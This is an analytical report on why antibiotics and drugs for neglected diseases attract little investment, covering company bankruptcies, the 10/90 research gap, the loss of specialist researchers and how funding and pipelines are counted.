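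Achaogen's antibiotic Zemdri went on sale in July 2018 and brought in $0.8 million by the end of the year. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019) reported that the company lost $186 million in 2018 and that its cash fell from $164 million to $31 million. Achaogen cut its workforce by more than 80% but still filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, ten months after Zemdri was approved.

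The Indian company Cipla bought most of the rights for $4.65 million plus possible later payments, and a Chinese company bought the rights for China for $4.5 million, according to Hogan Lovells (2020), the law firm that handled the sales. The two upfront payments came to less than 2% of what Achaogen had raised. Cipla then gave up on selling the drug in Europe because it judged that meeting the regulator's requirements would cost too much.

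Achaogen's failure had other causes besides the market. BioPharma Dive connected the tiny sales to the FDA's limited approval, and six months is a short time to judge a hospital drug. Still, a company with one new product has to survive the early years of slow sales, and Achaogen was spending far more than it could earn. Even with four antibiotics on the market in 2019, Melinta did not expect to make a profit in the near future, according to BioWorld's *A decade of incentives to promote antibiotic development*.

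The Irish company Iterum Therapeutics had a pill, Orlynvah, so fixed hospital payments were not its main obstacle. In October 2024, Orlynvah became the first oral penem antibiotic to win FDA approval. The FDA had worried that inappropriate use would encourage resistance, and it limited the approval to women with uncomplicated urinary tract infections who had few or no other oral options, according to RTTNews' *Iterum Therapeutics files wind up petition* (2026). Urinary infections are very common, but this restriction left Iterum with only a small part of the market.

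Iterum launched its antibiotic Orlynvah in August 2025. That quarter it had sales of $400,000 and expenses of $6.5 million, and it ended September with $11 million in cash, according to Fierce Pharma's *Iterum initiates wind-down after failure to offload antibiotic with sluggish sales* (2026). It expected sales of $5 million to $15 million in 2026. At the same rate of spending, its expenses for the year would have been about $26 million.

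In February 2026 Iterum Therapeutics (2026) announced that it had signed up the last of the three largest companies that manage Medicare's drug coverage, but better access to patients came too late to save it. Shareholders had rejected proposals that would have let the company issue more shares, and talks with two possible buyers failed, as Reuters reported. On 27 March, seven months after the launch, Iterum asked Ireland's High Court to wind it up, which the court did on 13 April.

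### Where the investors went

The two bankruptcies seem to be part of a wider pattern. Evans and colleagues cite an industry count of 12 antibiotic companies that had gone public over a decade, of which only five were still active. Investors had noticed, and in 2024 only about $150 million of the roughly $26 billion invested in venture-backed biotechnology companies, or 0.6%, went to companies developing antibacterial drugs.

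That figure comes from CIDRAP's *We must address the market challenges behind microbiome-sparing antibiotics*, a commentary by Henry Skinner, who runs a fund that invests in antibiotic companies and so has an interest in publicizing the gap. A 2022 analysis by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found a similar gap. Over the previous decade, antibiotics had attracted less than $200 million a year, under 1% of biotechnology venture money, while yearly investment in cancer companies had grown from $800 million to $6.4 billion.

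At least 80% of possible new antibiotics come from small firms that depend on venture capital. A venture fund earns its return when a larger company buys the firm or the firm sells shares to the public. If the drug will sell little, nobody will pay much for the firm, however good the science is.

### Was the science too hard?

A rival explanation is that companies left the field because they could not find new antibiotics. From the 1990s, many adopted a new method, picking a protein that bacteria need and testing large collections of chemicals against it. According to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, companies began closing their anti-infective divisions after such methods failed to produce new drugs.

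Antibacterial drugs also became less likely to succeed in human trials. Of those that entered development in the 1980s and 1990s, 40% won approval, compared with 23% of those from 2000 to 2009, according to *Pandemic preparedness*. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* puts the chance of approval from the start of preclinical work at only 1.5% to 3.5%.

The imaginary drug had a better chance than that, about 6%. If its chance fell to 2.5% because more candidates failed in the laboratory, the peak sales it needs to break even would rise from $288 million to about $500 million a year. Even if every stage were certain to succeed, it would need sales of about $80 million a year, and at $50 million the project would lose about $40 million. Difficult science raises the sales that a company needs, but actual sales are usually too low even for a drug that is easy to develop.

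These calculations understate the scientific problem in one way. Evans and colleagues start their model with a chemical that already works against its target, so they leave out the cost of finding it, the stage at which the new methods failed. They argue that antibiotics are no riskier than other drugs because infections in animals predict results in people quite well. But they also note that antibiotics have done worse than other drugs in preclinical work, which fits the account of a failed search.

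Difficulty alone doesn't drive companies away from developing a drug. Failures and long trials make each successful cancer drug about four times as expensive to develop as an antibiotic, but investors keep funding cancer research because the successes earn so much.

There is also direct evidence that companies respond to better returns. Kong and Zhao (2025), in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, studied a US law that roughly doubled the period of market exclusivity for certain antibiotics. They found more research activity at several stages of development after the law than before it. This response is larger than we would expect from the worked example, where keeping generic copies away for ever added only $0.8 million to the imaginary drug's value. Companies may have expected larger sales or had drugs closer to launch, either of which would make the extra years worth more.

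Money seems to have done less to bring new kinds of antibiotic. Sertkaya and colleagues report that average yearly approvals rose from 0.8 to 1.4 after the exclusivity law passed in 2012, although the FDA had also simplified trials. A 2019 World Health Organization report found that most antibiotics in development were not substantially different from existing ones. Low returns better explain the collapse of Achaogen and Iterum, which had already solved their scientific problems. The failed search for new antibiotics better explains why so few drugs attack bacteria in a new way. The two causes have become harder to separate, because companies that closed their antibiotic divisions lost the staff who knew how to search.

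## How diseases of poor people were left without drugs

The makers of Zemdri and Orlynvah had customers who could pay but bought little. Drugs for diseases of poor people have many patients who need them but can pay little.

Sleeping sickness is an African infection, spread by tsetse flies, that usually kills people if untreated. *Fatal Imbalance* (2001), a report by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, put the number of people infected at up to 500,000. The imaginary antibiotic described earlier needed peak sales of about $288 million a year to repay its development. A sleeping sickness drug with the same costs and odds of success would reach that figure only if all 500,000 people paid $576 for it every year. But countries in sub-Saharan Africa were spending less than $6 a person a year on all health programmes, according to *Drug Development For Neglected Diseases* (Trouiller,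 Olliaro and colleagues, 2002). An effective drug would also have fewer buyers each year, because it would cure the people who took it.

A drug for a rare disease can be profitable if someone can pay a high price for it. Alglucerase, a drug for a rare inherited condition called Gaucher disease, cost about $150,000 per patient per year, so 2,000 patients would bring in $300 million a year. The US Orphan Drug Act encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases through tax credits and a period without competitors. Trouiller and colleagues describe it as a success in the United States. But a monopoly is worth little if customers cannot pay, and by 2002 no drug for a neglected disease had reached the market through the American law or its European equivalent.

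### What the market rewarded

Trouiller and colleagues compared drug sales with disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live in poor health, weighted by severity. In 1999 the world spent $307 on drugs for every DALY lost to non-infectious lung diseases such as asthma, and $3 for every DALY lost to tropical diseases.

Companies were willing to develop drugs for some infections. HIV caused far more illness in poor countries than in rich ones, yet companies developed 20 antiretroviral drugs within about 15 years. They did so because patients in rich countries also needed the drugs and governments there were committed to fighting the disease.

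For the same reason, Médecins Sans Frontières separates neglected diseases from the "most neglected". Malaria and tuberculosis have some customers in rich countries, including travellers. Sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis (spread by sandflies) and Chagas disease (a Latin American infection that can damage the heart) have almost none. In 2001 researchers sent questionnaires to the 20 largest drug companies, and 11 completed them. Five had spent money on tuberculosis research in the previous year, two on malaria, one on Chagas disease, one on leishmaniasis and none on sleeping sickness. Nobody checked the answers, and the companies that didn't reply may have spent differently.

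Governments could have paid in place of the missing customers. Médecins Sans Frontières argued that they did not because politicians respond to their own voters, and voters in the richest countries have other diseases. *Global distribution of research efforts* points out that the US National Institutes of Health doubled its budget between 1998 and 2002 on a promise of better health for Americans.

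### How an estimate became the 10/90 gap

The best-known figure for this neglect came from the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international body. Its 1990 report estimated that $1.6 billion of the $30 billion the world spent on health research in 1986, or about 5%, went to the health problems of developing countries. Those countries had 93% of the world's years of potential life lost, according to a summary in the Institute of Medicine's *Global Health in Transition* (1996). This measure counts the years between a person's death and the age they might have reached, so it gives most weight to the deaths of children and none to illness that doesn't kill.

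Developing countries provided $685 million of the $1.6 billion. Rich countries provided the other $950 million, but transferred only $150 million of that to developing countries.

The Global Forum for Health Research, which began work in 1998 with money from the World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, campaigned against this imbalance, which it called the 10/90 gap. The meaning changed as people repeated it. In *Prioritizing International Health* (Eberlee, 2001), the Forum's head, Louis Currat, said that less than 10% of research spending went to 90% of the global disease burden. *Progress is slow in narrowing the health research divide* (Abbasi, 2001) instead referred to 90% of the world's health problems.

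The Commission's 93% was a narrower figure, a share of early deaths in a group of countries. People in those countries also have heart disease, depression and cancer. In Trouiller and colleagues' table, cardiovascular disease accounted for 9.7% of the disease burden in low- and middle-income countries, and tropical diseases for 10.2%. Much of the research that rich countries fund therefore concerns illnesses that poor people also have, even if they cannot afford the resulting drugs.

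The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. On the Commission's figures, each year of life lost in rich countries attracted more than 200 times as much research money as a year lost in poor ones. "10/90" taken literally gives a ratio of 81. *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* found that 26 diseases caused 14% of the global disease burden but received 1.3% of health research spending, about a twelfth as much money per DALY as all other conditions together. This last ratio compares diseases, while the earlier ones compare countries, so its smaller size is not a sign of progress.

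Research spending on the 26 diseases also ranged from $1 to $9,571 per DALY, with a median of $28, so no single ratio describes them well.

The Forum's supporters did not always treat the number as exact. *Monitoring Financial Flows for Health Research 2008* (Burke and Matlin, 2008), which the Forum itself published, called it a symbol of unfair distribution and admitted that no country routinely collected and reported data on its health research spending. *The Global Forum for Health Research* (World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, 2009) called it a "metaphor". The number is a reasonable metaphor for the direction of the imbalance, but a poor guide to how much money each disease should get.

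### Counting new drugs

Counting finished drugs avoids the problem of tracing research money. Trouiller and colleagues searched the medical literature and the records of the American and European drug regulators, and found that 1,393 drugs with new active ingredients had reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which together caused 11.4% of the world's disease burden. Relative to disease burden, a new drug was 13 times as likely to be for cancer or a nervous system disorder as for a neglected disease.

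Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, repeated the count with the same method and found 32 drugs. They also found that five of the original 16 fell outside the period. For example, the tuberculosis drug pyrazinamide dated from 1954, and one malaria combination was not approved until 2000. The largest difference was in tuberculosis, where they found 12 drugs instead of three. Their count included fixed combinations, which put several drugs into one product, so some of the extra entries may not be new chemicals.

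The correction doubles the number without changing the picture much. Even 32 drugs would be only 2.3% of the total.

Pedrique and colleagues counted 850 new products from 2000 to 2011, of which 37 were for neglected diseases, according to *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* (Malan, Lasseur and colleagues, 2024). Of the 37 products, 25 were new formulations or new uses of existing drugs, eight were vaccines and only four were new chemical entities.

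| Count | Period | For neglected diseases | All new products counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouiller and colleagues, new chemical entities | 1975–1999 | 16 | 1,393 | 1.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues, recount | 1975–1999 | 32 | 1,393 (not recounted) | 2.3% |
| Pedrique and colleagues, all products | 2000–2011 | 37 | 850 | 4.4% |
| Pedrique and colleagues, new chemical entities | 2000–2011 | 4 | 336 | 1.2% |

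The 1.1% and 4.4% shares are not directly comparable, because the 4.4% includes vaccines and reworked older drugs, while the earlier count left out vaccines for these diseases and nearly all reworked drugs. Among new chemical entities, the share hardly changed. New formulations can still matter a great deal to patients, for example by letting a child take a drug that used to come only in adult doses.

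In their recount, Cohen and colleagues used a broader definition of neglected disease and found 26 new products between 2000 and May 2009. Progress was uneven, with 11 products for malaria, 10 for children's HIV treatment and none for tuberculosis, although tuberculosis had received similar funding to malaria.

Malan and colleagues at the WHO tracked, up to 2022, the names that companies must obtain for new drug substances, usually during early human trials. Of the 92 substances against infections and parasites that reached the market in the last two decades, 66 were antivirals. Cancer drugs and drugs that act on the immune system made up 56% of the new names in the final decade.

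### New drugs or better delivery?

Critics of the 10/90 gap argue that it draws attention to the wrong problem, because more research will not help patients who can't get cheap treatments that already exist. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who promoted the slogan. Burke and Matlin wrote that existing, cost-effective technologies could prevent most child deaths. Currat told Eberlee that pneumonia was still the largest cause of disease because people could not get care, or got the wrong treatment when they did. For parasitic worms, Cohen and colleagues counted nine effective drugs and concluded that getting them to people was more urgent than developing another.

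The critics are right about worms and probably about much of childhood pneumonia, but wrong about diseases whose existing drugs were inadequate. Until shortly before 2001, doctors treated sleeping sickness with a painful arsenic-based medicine. Drugs for Chagas disease worked only in children. Malaria and leishmaniasis parasites were becoming resistant to existing drugs, and tuberculosis treatment took so long that shortening it was a research goal.

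A new drug can also make treatment easier to deliver. Fexinidazole, a course of pills for sleeping sickness, replaced toxic treatments that were hard to give in remote places. The drug company Sanofi and the non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) developed it together. The compound had already been named in 1977, and it went unfinished for decades mainly because no one would pay to complete the work.

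### Drugs that somebody else paid for

Some drugs for poor people's diseases were developed because another buyer wanted them, or something similar. Colonial governments needed to protect their staff and workers, and according to Trouiller and colleagues, most of the medicines used against tropical diseases in 2002 originated in colonial needs in the first part of the twentieth century. Interest faded as the colonial powers withdrew, but armies still sent soldiers to places with malaria. The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research in the United States discovered the malaria drug mefloquine and later developed it with a company and a WHO research programme.

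Other drugs came from research on diseases of rich countries. Companies first developed eflornithine and miltefosine to treat cancer, but eflornithine turned out to work against sleeping sickness and miltefosine against leishmaniasis. Such discoveries don't guarantee a supply of the drug. Malan and colleagues say that oral eflornithine would be unavailable today without the campaigns of the 1990s.

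Ivermectin is the best-known example, and the livestock market made it possible. The American company Merck developed it from a soil bacterium that Japanese researchers had collected, and began selling it in 1981 to rid animals of parasites. A worm related to some of these parasites causes river blindness in people, mostly in Africa. Blackflies spread the worm, and its larvae move through the skin and into the eyes. Merck already knew how to make the drug and was profiting from it, so it mainly had to pay for trials in people.

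Those trials succeeded, but the patients were among the poorest people in the world and could not have paid enough to matter to Merck. In 1987 the company promised to give the drug away for as long as people needed it. One dose once or twice a year controls the disease, but treatment has to continue for many years because ivermectin does not kill most of the adult worms.

Even donated drugs cost money to deliver. Cohen and colleagues name ivermectin as a drug whose affordability is not a great concern, but somebody has to take it to remote villages every year.

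Moxidectin was also a veterinary drug, but it took much longer to become a human medicine. It received its official name in 1990, and by 2001 the WHO research programme was testing it against river blindness, but the United States approved it for human use only in 2018. Malan and colleagues found no newer drug against worms on the market. Few other neglected diseases are caused by a parasite so similar to one that farmers pay to kill.

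### Aid cuts in 2025 and 2026

Research money for neglected diseases had fallen from its 2018 peak by the time Thi Hanh Cao, who raises money for DNDi, spoke to Devex, a news outlet that covers aid. "The party is over", she said of the attention that COVID-19 had brought to global health. She said that government support was falling and philanthropic support was growing, though few philanthropists were interested in these diseases (Patton, 2025, *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases*). Donors also increasingly tied their grants to particular projects. DNDi had to write 65 reports to donors in a year, and some projects waited until it found a grant for them.

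After that conversation, in January 2025, the United States ordered most of its foreign aid programmes to stop work, and it closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. Critics of the 10/90 gap had wanted more delivery of drugs, and USAID had helped to pay for distributing donated ones such as ivermectin, so the cuts affected delivery as well as research. In early 2026 American lawmakers agreed on a $50 billion foreign assistance budget, more than President Trump had requested, but that total covers far more than health.

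By May 2026 DNDi had delivered fourteen new treatments. Progress against some diseases makes them harder to fund. Cao told Patton that the Democratic Republic of Congo was reporting only about 400 cases of sleeping sickness a year, although the true number might be higher. DNDi wants to eliminate the disease, so it has to pay to find and treat the remaining patients, but the private investors it now hopes to attract usually prefer diseases that affect many people.

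## How antibiotic expertise was lost when companies left

A compound can become a medicine after decades of disuse, as fexinidazole did, but the expertise needed to develop compounds is harder to preserve. When a company closes its antibiotic laboratory, its researchers need salaries and find other work, and much of what they learned goes with them or stays in the company's files.

### Who left, and when

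According to *Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, almost every drug company was looking for antibiotics in the early 1980s, and so many were on sale that it was hard to find a market for a new one. As companies merged, they closed research departments and abandoned compounds. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that most large companies left the field between 2000 and 2010. *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance* reports that more than 25 companies have given up antibiotic research since the 1980s.

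AstraZeneca announced in January 2014 that it would close its research unit in Bangalore. In 2015 it moved its early antibiotic research into a new company, Entasis. In 2016 it sold Pfizer the rights to its marketed and late-stage antibiotics, mostly for countries outside the United States. Johnson & Johnson has also cut back in recent years.

Sanofi and Novartis both left antibiotic research in 2018, but their teams fared very differently. That March, Evotec and Sanofi (2018) announced that Sanofi would hand its infectious disease research near Lyon to Evotec, a German company that does drug research for others. About 100 employees moved, along with more than 10 research projects and €60 million. Fierce Biotech's *Evotec seals deal for Sanofi's infectious disease unit* reported that Evotec expected to have 180 infectious disease researchers as a result. All the transferred compounds were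 still preclinical, according to BioWorld's *Evotec gets $74M up front in Sanofi asset transfer deal*, and Sanofi kept an option to develop and sell them.

Novartis announced its exit that July. It closed its antibacterial and antiviral research in Emeryville, California, and cut about 140 jobs, as Bloomberg's *Novartis exits antibiotics research, cuts 140 jobs in Bay Area* (2018) reported. It offered its early projects to other companies, along with LYS228, an antibiotic it was already testing in patients.

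Jennifer Leeds led antibacterial research at Novartis. Leeds (2025), in *When passion is not enough*, recalls that her group was at its peak in 2017, with more than 100 people. Within months of the company's decision to leave the field, they had cleared the laboratories, drafted papers, packaged projects for sale and made public more than a dozen years of data and bacterial strains. When she wrote, only three of roughly 100 colleagues still worked full-time on antibacterial research, all at the same organisation. Leeds moved to another job at Novartis, exhausted from justifying her team's existence and with a family to support.

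### Counting the researchers who remain

The main attempt to measure the wider loss is *Leaving the Lab* (2024), by the AMR (antimicrobial resistance) Industry Alliance. The Alliance is a coalition of drug and diagnostics companies that wants governments to pay more for antibiotic research. Leeds contributed to the study, so her account and the Alliance's are not fully independent.

The Alliance searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for clinical trials published from 1985 to 2022 with the name of an antibiotic or antifungal drug in the title, and counted their authors. The number of authors fell from 3,599 in 1995, the peak year, to 1,827 in 2020. The number with at least three such papers fell from about 1,300 to fewer than 700.

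The author count that Think Global Health's *Vanishing Workforce* calls "a good proxy for experts in the lab" mostly misses those experts. Chemists who design molecules seldom write up clinical trials. The method would also leave out somebody testing an unnamed compound on bacteria, and its list of drug names omits LYS228. It would include a doctor comparing two doses of amoxicillin, a cheap drug from the 1970s, so some of the decline may come from fewer trials of old drugs.

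The number of trial papers fell 63%, from 586 in 1995 to 216 in 2022, while the number of authors fell by about half between 1995 and 2020. The average paper had about six authors in 1995 and ten in 2020, and without this increase the number of researchers would appear to have fallen further.

The Alliance also estimated that about 3,000 people worldwide now work on antimicrobial drugs. It used three methods and averaged their low and high estimates.

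| Method | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects running in 2020, times the number of people on each | 818 | 8,278 |
| All authors of trial papers, plus inventors on patents | 2,014 | 3,546 |
| Authors with at least three trial papers, plus inventors on patents | 821 | 2,353 |
| Average | 1,218 | 4,726 |

The first method starts with 818 projects and assumes that each has between 1 and 10.12 researchers. The upper figure is the average number of authors on a trial paper. Most of the range comes from that assumption. The average estimate also leaves out a 2017 estimate of about 500 researchers, which the Alliance lists beside its own.

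The Alliance's headline comparison is unfair. It sets the middle estimate of 3,000 antibiotic researchers against the high estimates for cancer and HIV, "as many as" 46,000 and 5,000 researchers. The middle estimates for those fields are about 29,500 and 3,900. The Alliance also searched for papers on cancer drugs by subject label, but for papers on antibiotics only by the words in their titles. Cancer research is certainly much larger than antibiotic research, but the evidence that HIV research is also larger is weak.

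The Alliance's researchers looked up the LinkedIn profiles of 152 people who had worked at six small antimicrobial companies in financial trouble. Most left the field at their first change of job, after which 38 were still working on antimicrobials. The Alliance says only 10% remained by the second change, which seems to refer to 12 people. But its figures for that change appear to cover only 59 people, so the true share may be nearer 20%. Struggling companies are the most likely to lose staff, so these losses may not be typical of the whole field.

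The field may have stopped shrinking, by one measure. *Multi-year analysis of the global preclinical antibacterial pipeline* found 141 groups with a preclinical drug candidate, and the number has stayed between 121 and 145 in four reviews since 2019. The total doesn't measure how experienced the groups are.

### Why returning money buys less

Some of the lost knowledge was never written down. Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, have an outer membrane that keeps many drugs out, and pumps that expel drugs that get in. Leeds's team was studying this barrier when Novartis shut the team down. A chemist who has altered hundreds of molecules to get past the barrier learns which changes are worth trying, and little of this is published in journals. People who run trials also learn from experience, such as which hospitals see enough patients with a resistant infection.

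Companies record their test results but often keep them private, because a company gains nothing from preparing data from an abandoned project for outsiders and might still sell the compound one day. Other teams may spend years on the same idea without knowing that it failed. BioCentury's *Achaogen furnishes data for Pew antibiotic platform targeting Gram-negative bacteria* (2018) gives an example of the information in such files that would help other researchers. Achaogen, the maker of Zemdri, had stopped work on drugs that block LpxC, an enzyme that bacteria use to build their outer membrane, after finding signs of toxicity.

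Leeds expects newcomers to the field to repeat old mistakes because few experienced researchers are left to train or criticise them.

There are also fewer people to judge the work. Leeds mentions peer reviewers and members of grant panels, and the Alliance adds staff at drug regulators. The loss of expertise hurts push funding most, because it depends on such people to choose the teams, but a pull incentive also needs experienced teams to compete for the reward.

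Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experienced researcher can train two newcomers at a time and that training takes five years. If a field still has 100 experienced researchers when new money arrives, it can have 300 after five years. If it has shrunk to 25, it can have 75 after five years and 225 after ten. A funder who immediately offered the smaller field enough money for 300 people would have to leave most of it unspent, give it to beginners without supervisors, or bid up the salaries of the 25.

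The recovery would be faster if the people who left came back. Chemists who now make cancer drugs still have their chemistry skills, and Leeds has kept in touch with the field since leaving it. But some of her colleagues have retired, and the rest have careers elsewhere that they would not give up for a short grant.

The scientists at the large companies knew in detail what had failed and why. That knowledge would save a new team time, but it would not show the team where to look, because the companies' main search method had failed to produce new drugs. Rebuilding the workforce may therefore restore the field's ability to improve known kinds of antibiotic sooner than it leads to new kinds.

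### Attempts to keep the knowledge

The blog Antibiotics: The Perfect Storm (2018) described a programme that GARDP, a non-profit antibiotic developer, set up to recover data on antibiotics that companies had abandoned or withdrawn. The programme's best-known part is REVIVE, a website that GARDP launched in 2018 to share knowledge and connect new researchers with experienced ones, including some who have retired. REVIVE also has expert articles and an encyclopaedia of antimicrobial terms.

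REVIVE's free online seminars have been its most popular part. GARDP (2022) reported that it had held 49 by May 2022, with an average of 185 participants, and that more than 9,000 people from over 120 countries had taken part. But 49 times 185 is 9,065, so the 9,000 figure seems to count attendances, with someone who watched five seminars counted five times. The figures show demand for teaching, but not how many participants went on to work on antibiotics. REVIVE was still running in 2026, when the BEAM Alliance's *REVIVE Webinar* notice advertised a September session on the continuing loss of experts.

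In September 2018 the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, opened SPARK, a free online database meant to save data and help scientists learn how molecules enter Gram-negative bacteria and stay inside. Companies that contribute keep ownership of their data but let others use it for research, according to Pew's *Information-Sharing Platform to Fill Knowledge Gaps Impeding Antibiotic Innovation* (2017).

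Achaogen was the first company to contribute to SPARK, giving its LpxC results in October 2018. It filed for bankruptcy six months later, so SPARK may have saved data that would otherwise have been hard to find. Novartis then gave results from projects on three related enzymes, LpxA, LpxD and LpxK, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novartis Provides Data to SPARK, Pew's Platform for Antibiotic Discovery Research*. Merck and the Japanese company Kyorin also contributed.

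After about three years SPARK had more than 800 users and held nearly 160,000 compounds, according to Global Cause. It had only a little over 120,000 data points, so many compounds must have had no test results. The number of users doesn't show whether anyone found a better drug or avoided a dead end. In November 2021 Pew passed the data to a University of Queensland project that looks for new antibiotics. The contributions from the four companies are still free to download from Collaborative Drug Discovery's *SPARK data downloads*, but a newcomer cannot learn from a file of results why the chemists tried one molecule and not another.

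Moving a whole team preserves more of that judgement. Entasis, AstraZeneca's spin-out, won FDA approval in 2023 for a drug against *Acinetobacter*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia in hospital patients. Another company, Innoviva, had bought Entasis the year before. The approval was a success, but we can't tell from one approval how well spin-outs usually do.

The Sanofi team also stayed together at first. Its new employer, Evotec, agreed to remain in Lyon for five years, according to Science & Enterprise (2018), and describes a site there with about 120 scientists working on drugs against infections. Evotec also joined the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim and the diagnostics company bioMérieux in founding Aurobac, a Lyon company developing treatments for resistant infections. But in March 2026, about eight years after taking over the team, Evotec announced that it would close four sites,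 including Lyon, and cut around 800 jobs across the company, according to Fierce Biotech's *Evotec reveals sweeping 800-person layoffs, more site closures as restructuring rolls on*. The team's members now face the same choice that Novartis's scientists faced in 2018.

Even a short gap in funding can therefore do lasting harm, because people leave within months and their replacements take years to train. Steady, modest funding may preserve more expertise than a larger sum that stops and starts. AI safety is a younger field and is growing quickly, so it has fewer veterans to lose, and its methods change fast enough that old know-how loses value sooner. But it may already have too few supervisors for its newcomers. A break in grants would most affect researchers working on topics that companies neglect, such as multi-agent safety, because AI companies could easily hire them to do something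 else.

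## Counting the shortfall in money and in products

Funders who want to keep research money steady need to know how much everyone else is spending. For neglected diseases, they can use G-FINDER, a yearly survey of research spending that covers every year since 2007. Policy Cures Research, an Australian think tank, ran it for many years, and Impact Global Health now publishes it. For antibiotics, the WHO counts the drugs in development, while for AI safety there are only scattered estimates.

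### How G-FINDER adds up the money

According to Policy Cures Research, the survey goes to more than 900 organisations in about 60 countries, up from 551 in 43 countries in its first year. The organisations include governments, charities, drug companies, and the laboratories and non-profits that receive the money. The Gates Foundation pays for the survey and is one of the largest funders in it.

An expert committee decides which diseases qualify. A disease must mainly affect people in poorer countries, have no product or only one that suits those countries badly, and lack a commercial market that would lead companies to do the research. The committee applies this test separately to each type of product for each disease. Spending on pneumonia drugs doesn't count, because they have a market, while spending on pneumonia vaccines counts only for certain strains, vaccine types and age groups.

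The total includes everything from basic research to studies of newly approved products. It leaves out the delivery of existing medicines, so it never included USAID's spending on distributing donated drugs.

Research money often passes through several organisations. If a government gives $10 million to a non-profit, which passes $8 million of it to a university, adding the two grants would give $18 million. G-FINDER's staff therefore ask organisations what they received as well as what they gave, and match the two records to count the $10 million only once.

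The staff also convert every figure into US dollars and adjust it for consumer prices in each country. In 2023, spending rose by almost 4% before the adjustment but fell slightly after it, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025).

Totals can also change because different organisations answer the survey. Small drug companies reported 22% more spending in 2023 than in 2022, but most of the increase came from companies new to the survey. Companies that answered in both years had cut their spending by nearly half. Spending on a vaccine against *Shigella*, which causes severe diarrhoea, disappeared from the figures because the vaccine had passed to an organisation that supplied no data.

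G-FINDER doesn't count money that a funder has promised but not yet paid. It also excludes contributions in kind, which are hard to value, as Policy Cures Research's *Introduction to the G-FINDER project* explains. Excluding them leaves out some of the most useful help that companies give, such as letting non-profit developers search their collections of chemicals.

### Where the money comes from

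In 2023 the world spent $4.17 billion on research into neglected diseases, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave $1.83 billion, the Gates Foundation $775 million and drug companies $619 million. Together they provided 77% of the total. All US government agencies, including the NIH, provided 47%.

The spending is also concentrated on a few diseases. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received 80% of the money that funders assigned to specific diseases. Research on trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, received nothing in 2023, after averaging $2.6 million a year in the decade before 2021.

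The newest data, released in November 2025, run to 2024, according to Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026). PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reported that spending fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row. The new release uses 2024 dollars, so the $97 million can't be subtracted directly from the earlier edition's 2023 total of $4.17 billion. If prices rose by about 3%, the 2023 total becomes $4.3 billion and the 2024 total about $4.2 billion. A reader who compared the two editions' headline totals could wrongly think that spending had risen.

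Drug companies' spending fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*. These figures do not include the American aid cuts of 2025. The US government was providing almost half of the money, so the next edition could show a much larger fall.

### Counting antibiotics in development

The WHO reviews the world's antibacterial products every year or so. A product qualifies if it contains at least one new active ingredient, no country has approved it, and it could treat a serious infection caused by bacteria on the WHO's priority list, which ranks the resistant bacteria for which new drugs are most needed. The review also includes products against two other species, *Clostridioides difficile* and *Helicobacter pylori*.

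WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) lists 90 such products that were in human trials or awaiting a regulator's decision on 15 February 2025, compared with 97 in the 2023 edition. Fifty were traditional antibiotics, meaning small molecules that act directly on bacteria. The other 40 included antibodies and viruses that infect bacteria. Another 232 products were in preclinical work.

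Since the 2023 edition, regulators had approved four products, developers had withdrawn ten, and five new ones had entered trials. Those changes alone would leave 88 products, so the WHO probably revised its list in other ways too. Each approval lowers the number of products in the pipeline, even though approval is the aim of the research.

The WHO's main test of innovation is cross-resistance. If bacteria resistant to an older antibiotic can also survive the new one, the new drug adds little. Many drugs in early trials have too little data to settle this, so the WHO checks whether the drug belongs to a new chemical class, attacks a new target in the bacteria, or works in a new way, any of which suggests that cross-resistance is unlikely. It counts tuberculosis drugs separately.

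| | Tuberculosis drugs | Other traditional antibiotics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed for innovation | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| No known cross-resistance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Too little data, but at least one good sign | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Potentially innovative in all | 9 | 15 | 24 |

Someone could therefore report 5, 11, 15 or 24 innovative antibiotics from the same review. The usual figure is 15, which leaves out tuberculosis drugs. Only five of the potentially innovative drugs work against a bacterium in the WHO's most urgent group, called critical, and these are not necessarily the five with no known cross-resistance.

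The conclusion can depend on which drugs count as innovative. The WHO describes the tuberculosis drugs as more innovative than the rest, which is true if only drugs with no known cross-resistance count (33% against 19%). If drugs with a promising sign count too, the tuberculosis drugs are slightly behind (50% against 56%). The 15 innovative drugs are 56% of the 27 assessed but 17% of the 90 products in the pipeline, many of which the WHO did not judge by these criteria.

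### What each count can miss

Research spending can fall because the research succeeded or because it failed. Spending totals alone don't show which, so the products need to be tracked too. Total spending on vaccines against bacterial pneumonia and meningitis fell from $136 million in 2013 to less than $20 million in 2023, after new vaccines had reached the market. Spending on HIV vaccines also fell, but partly because a leading candidate had failed in two trials.

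Product counts take longer to reflect changes in funding, since a drug that enters trials today depends on money spent years ago. They also leave out what happens after approval. Sulopenem, the antibiotic in Orlynvah, was one of the four products approved between the two WHO reviews, and its maker was being wound up 18 months later. Three of the four were traditional antibiotics, and none of those met the WHO's criteria for innovation.

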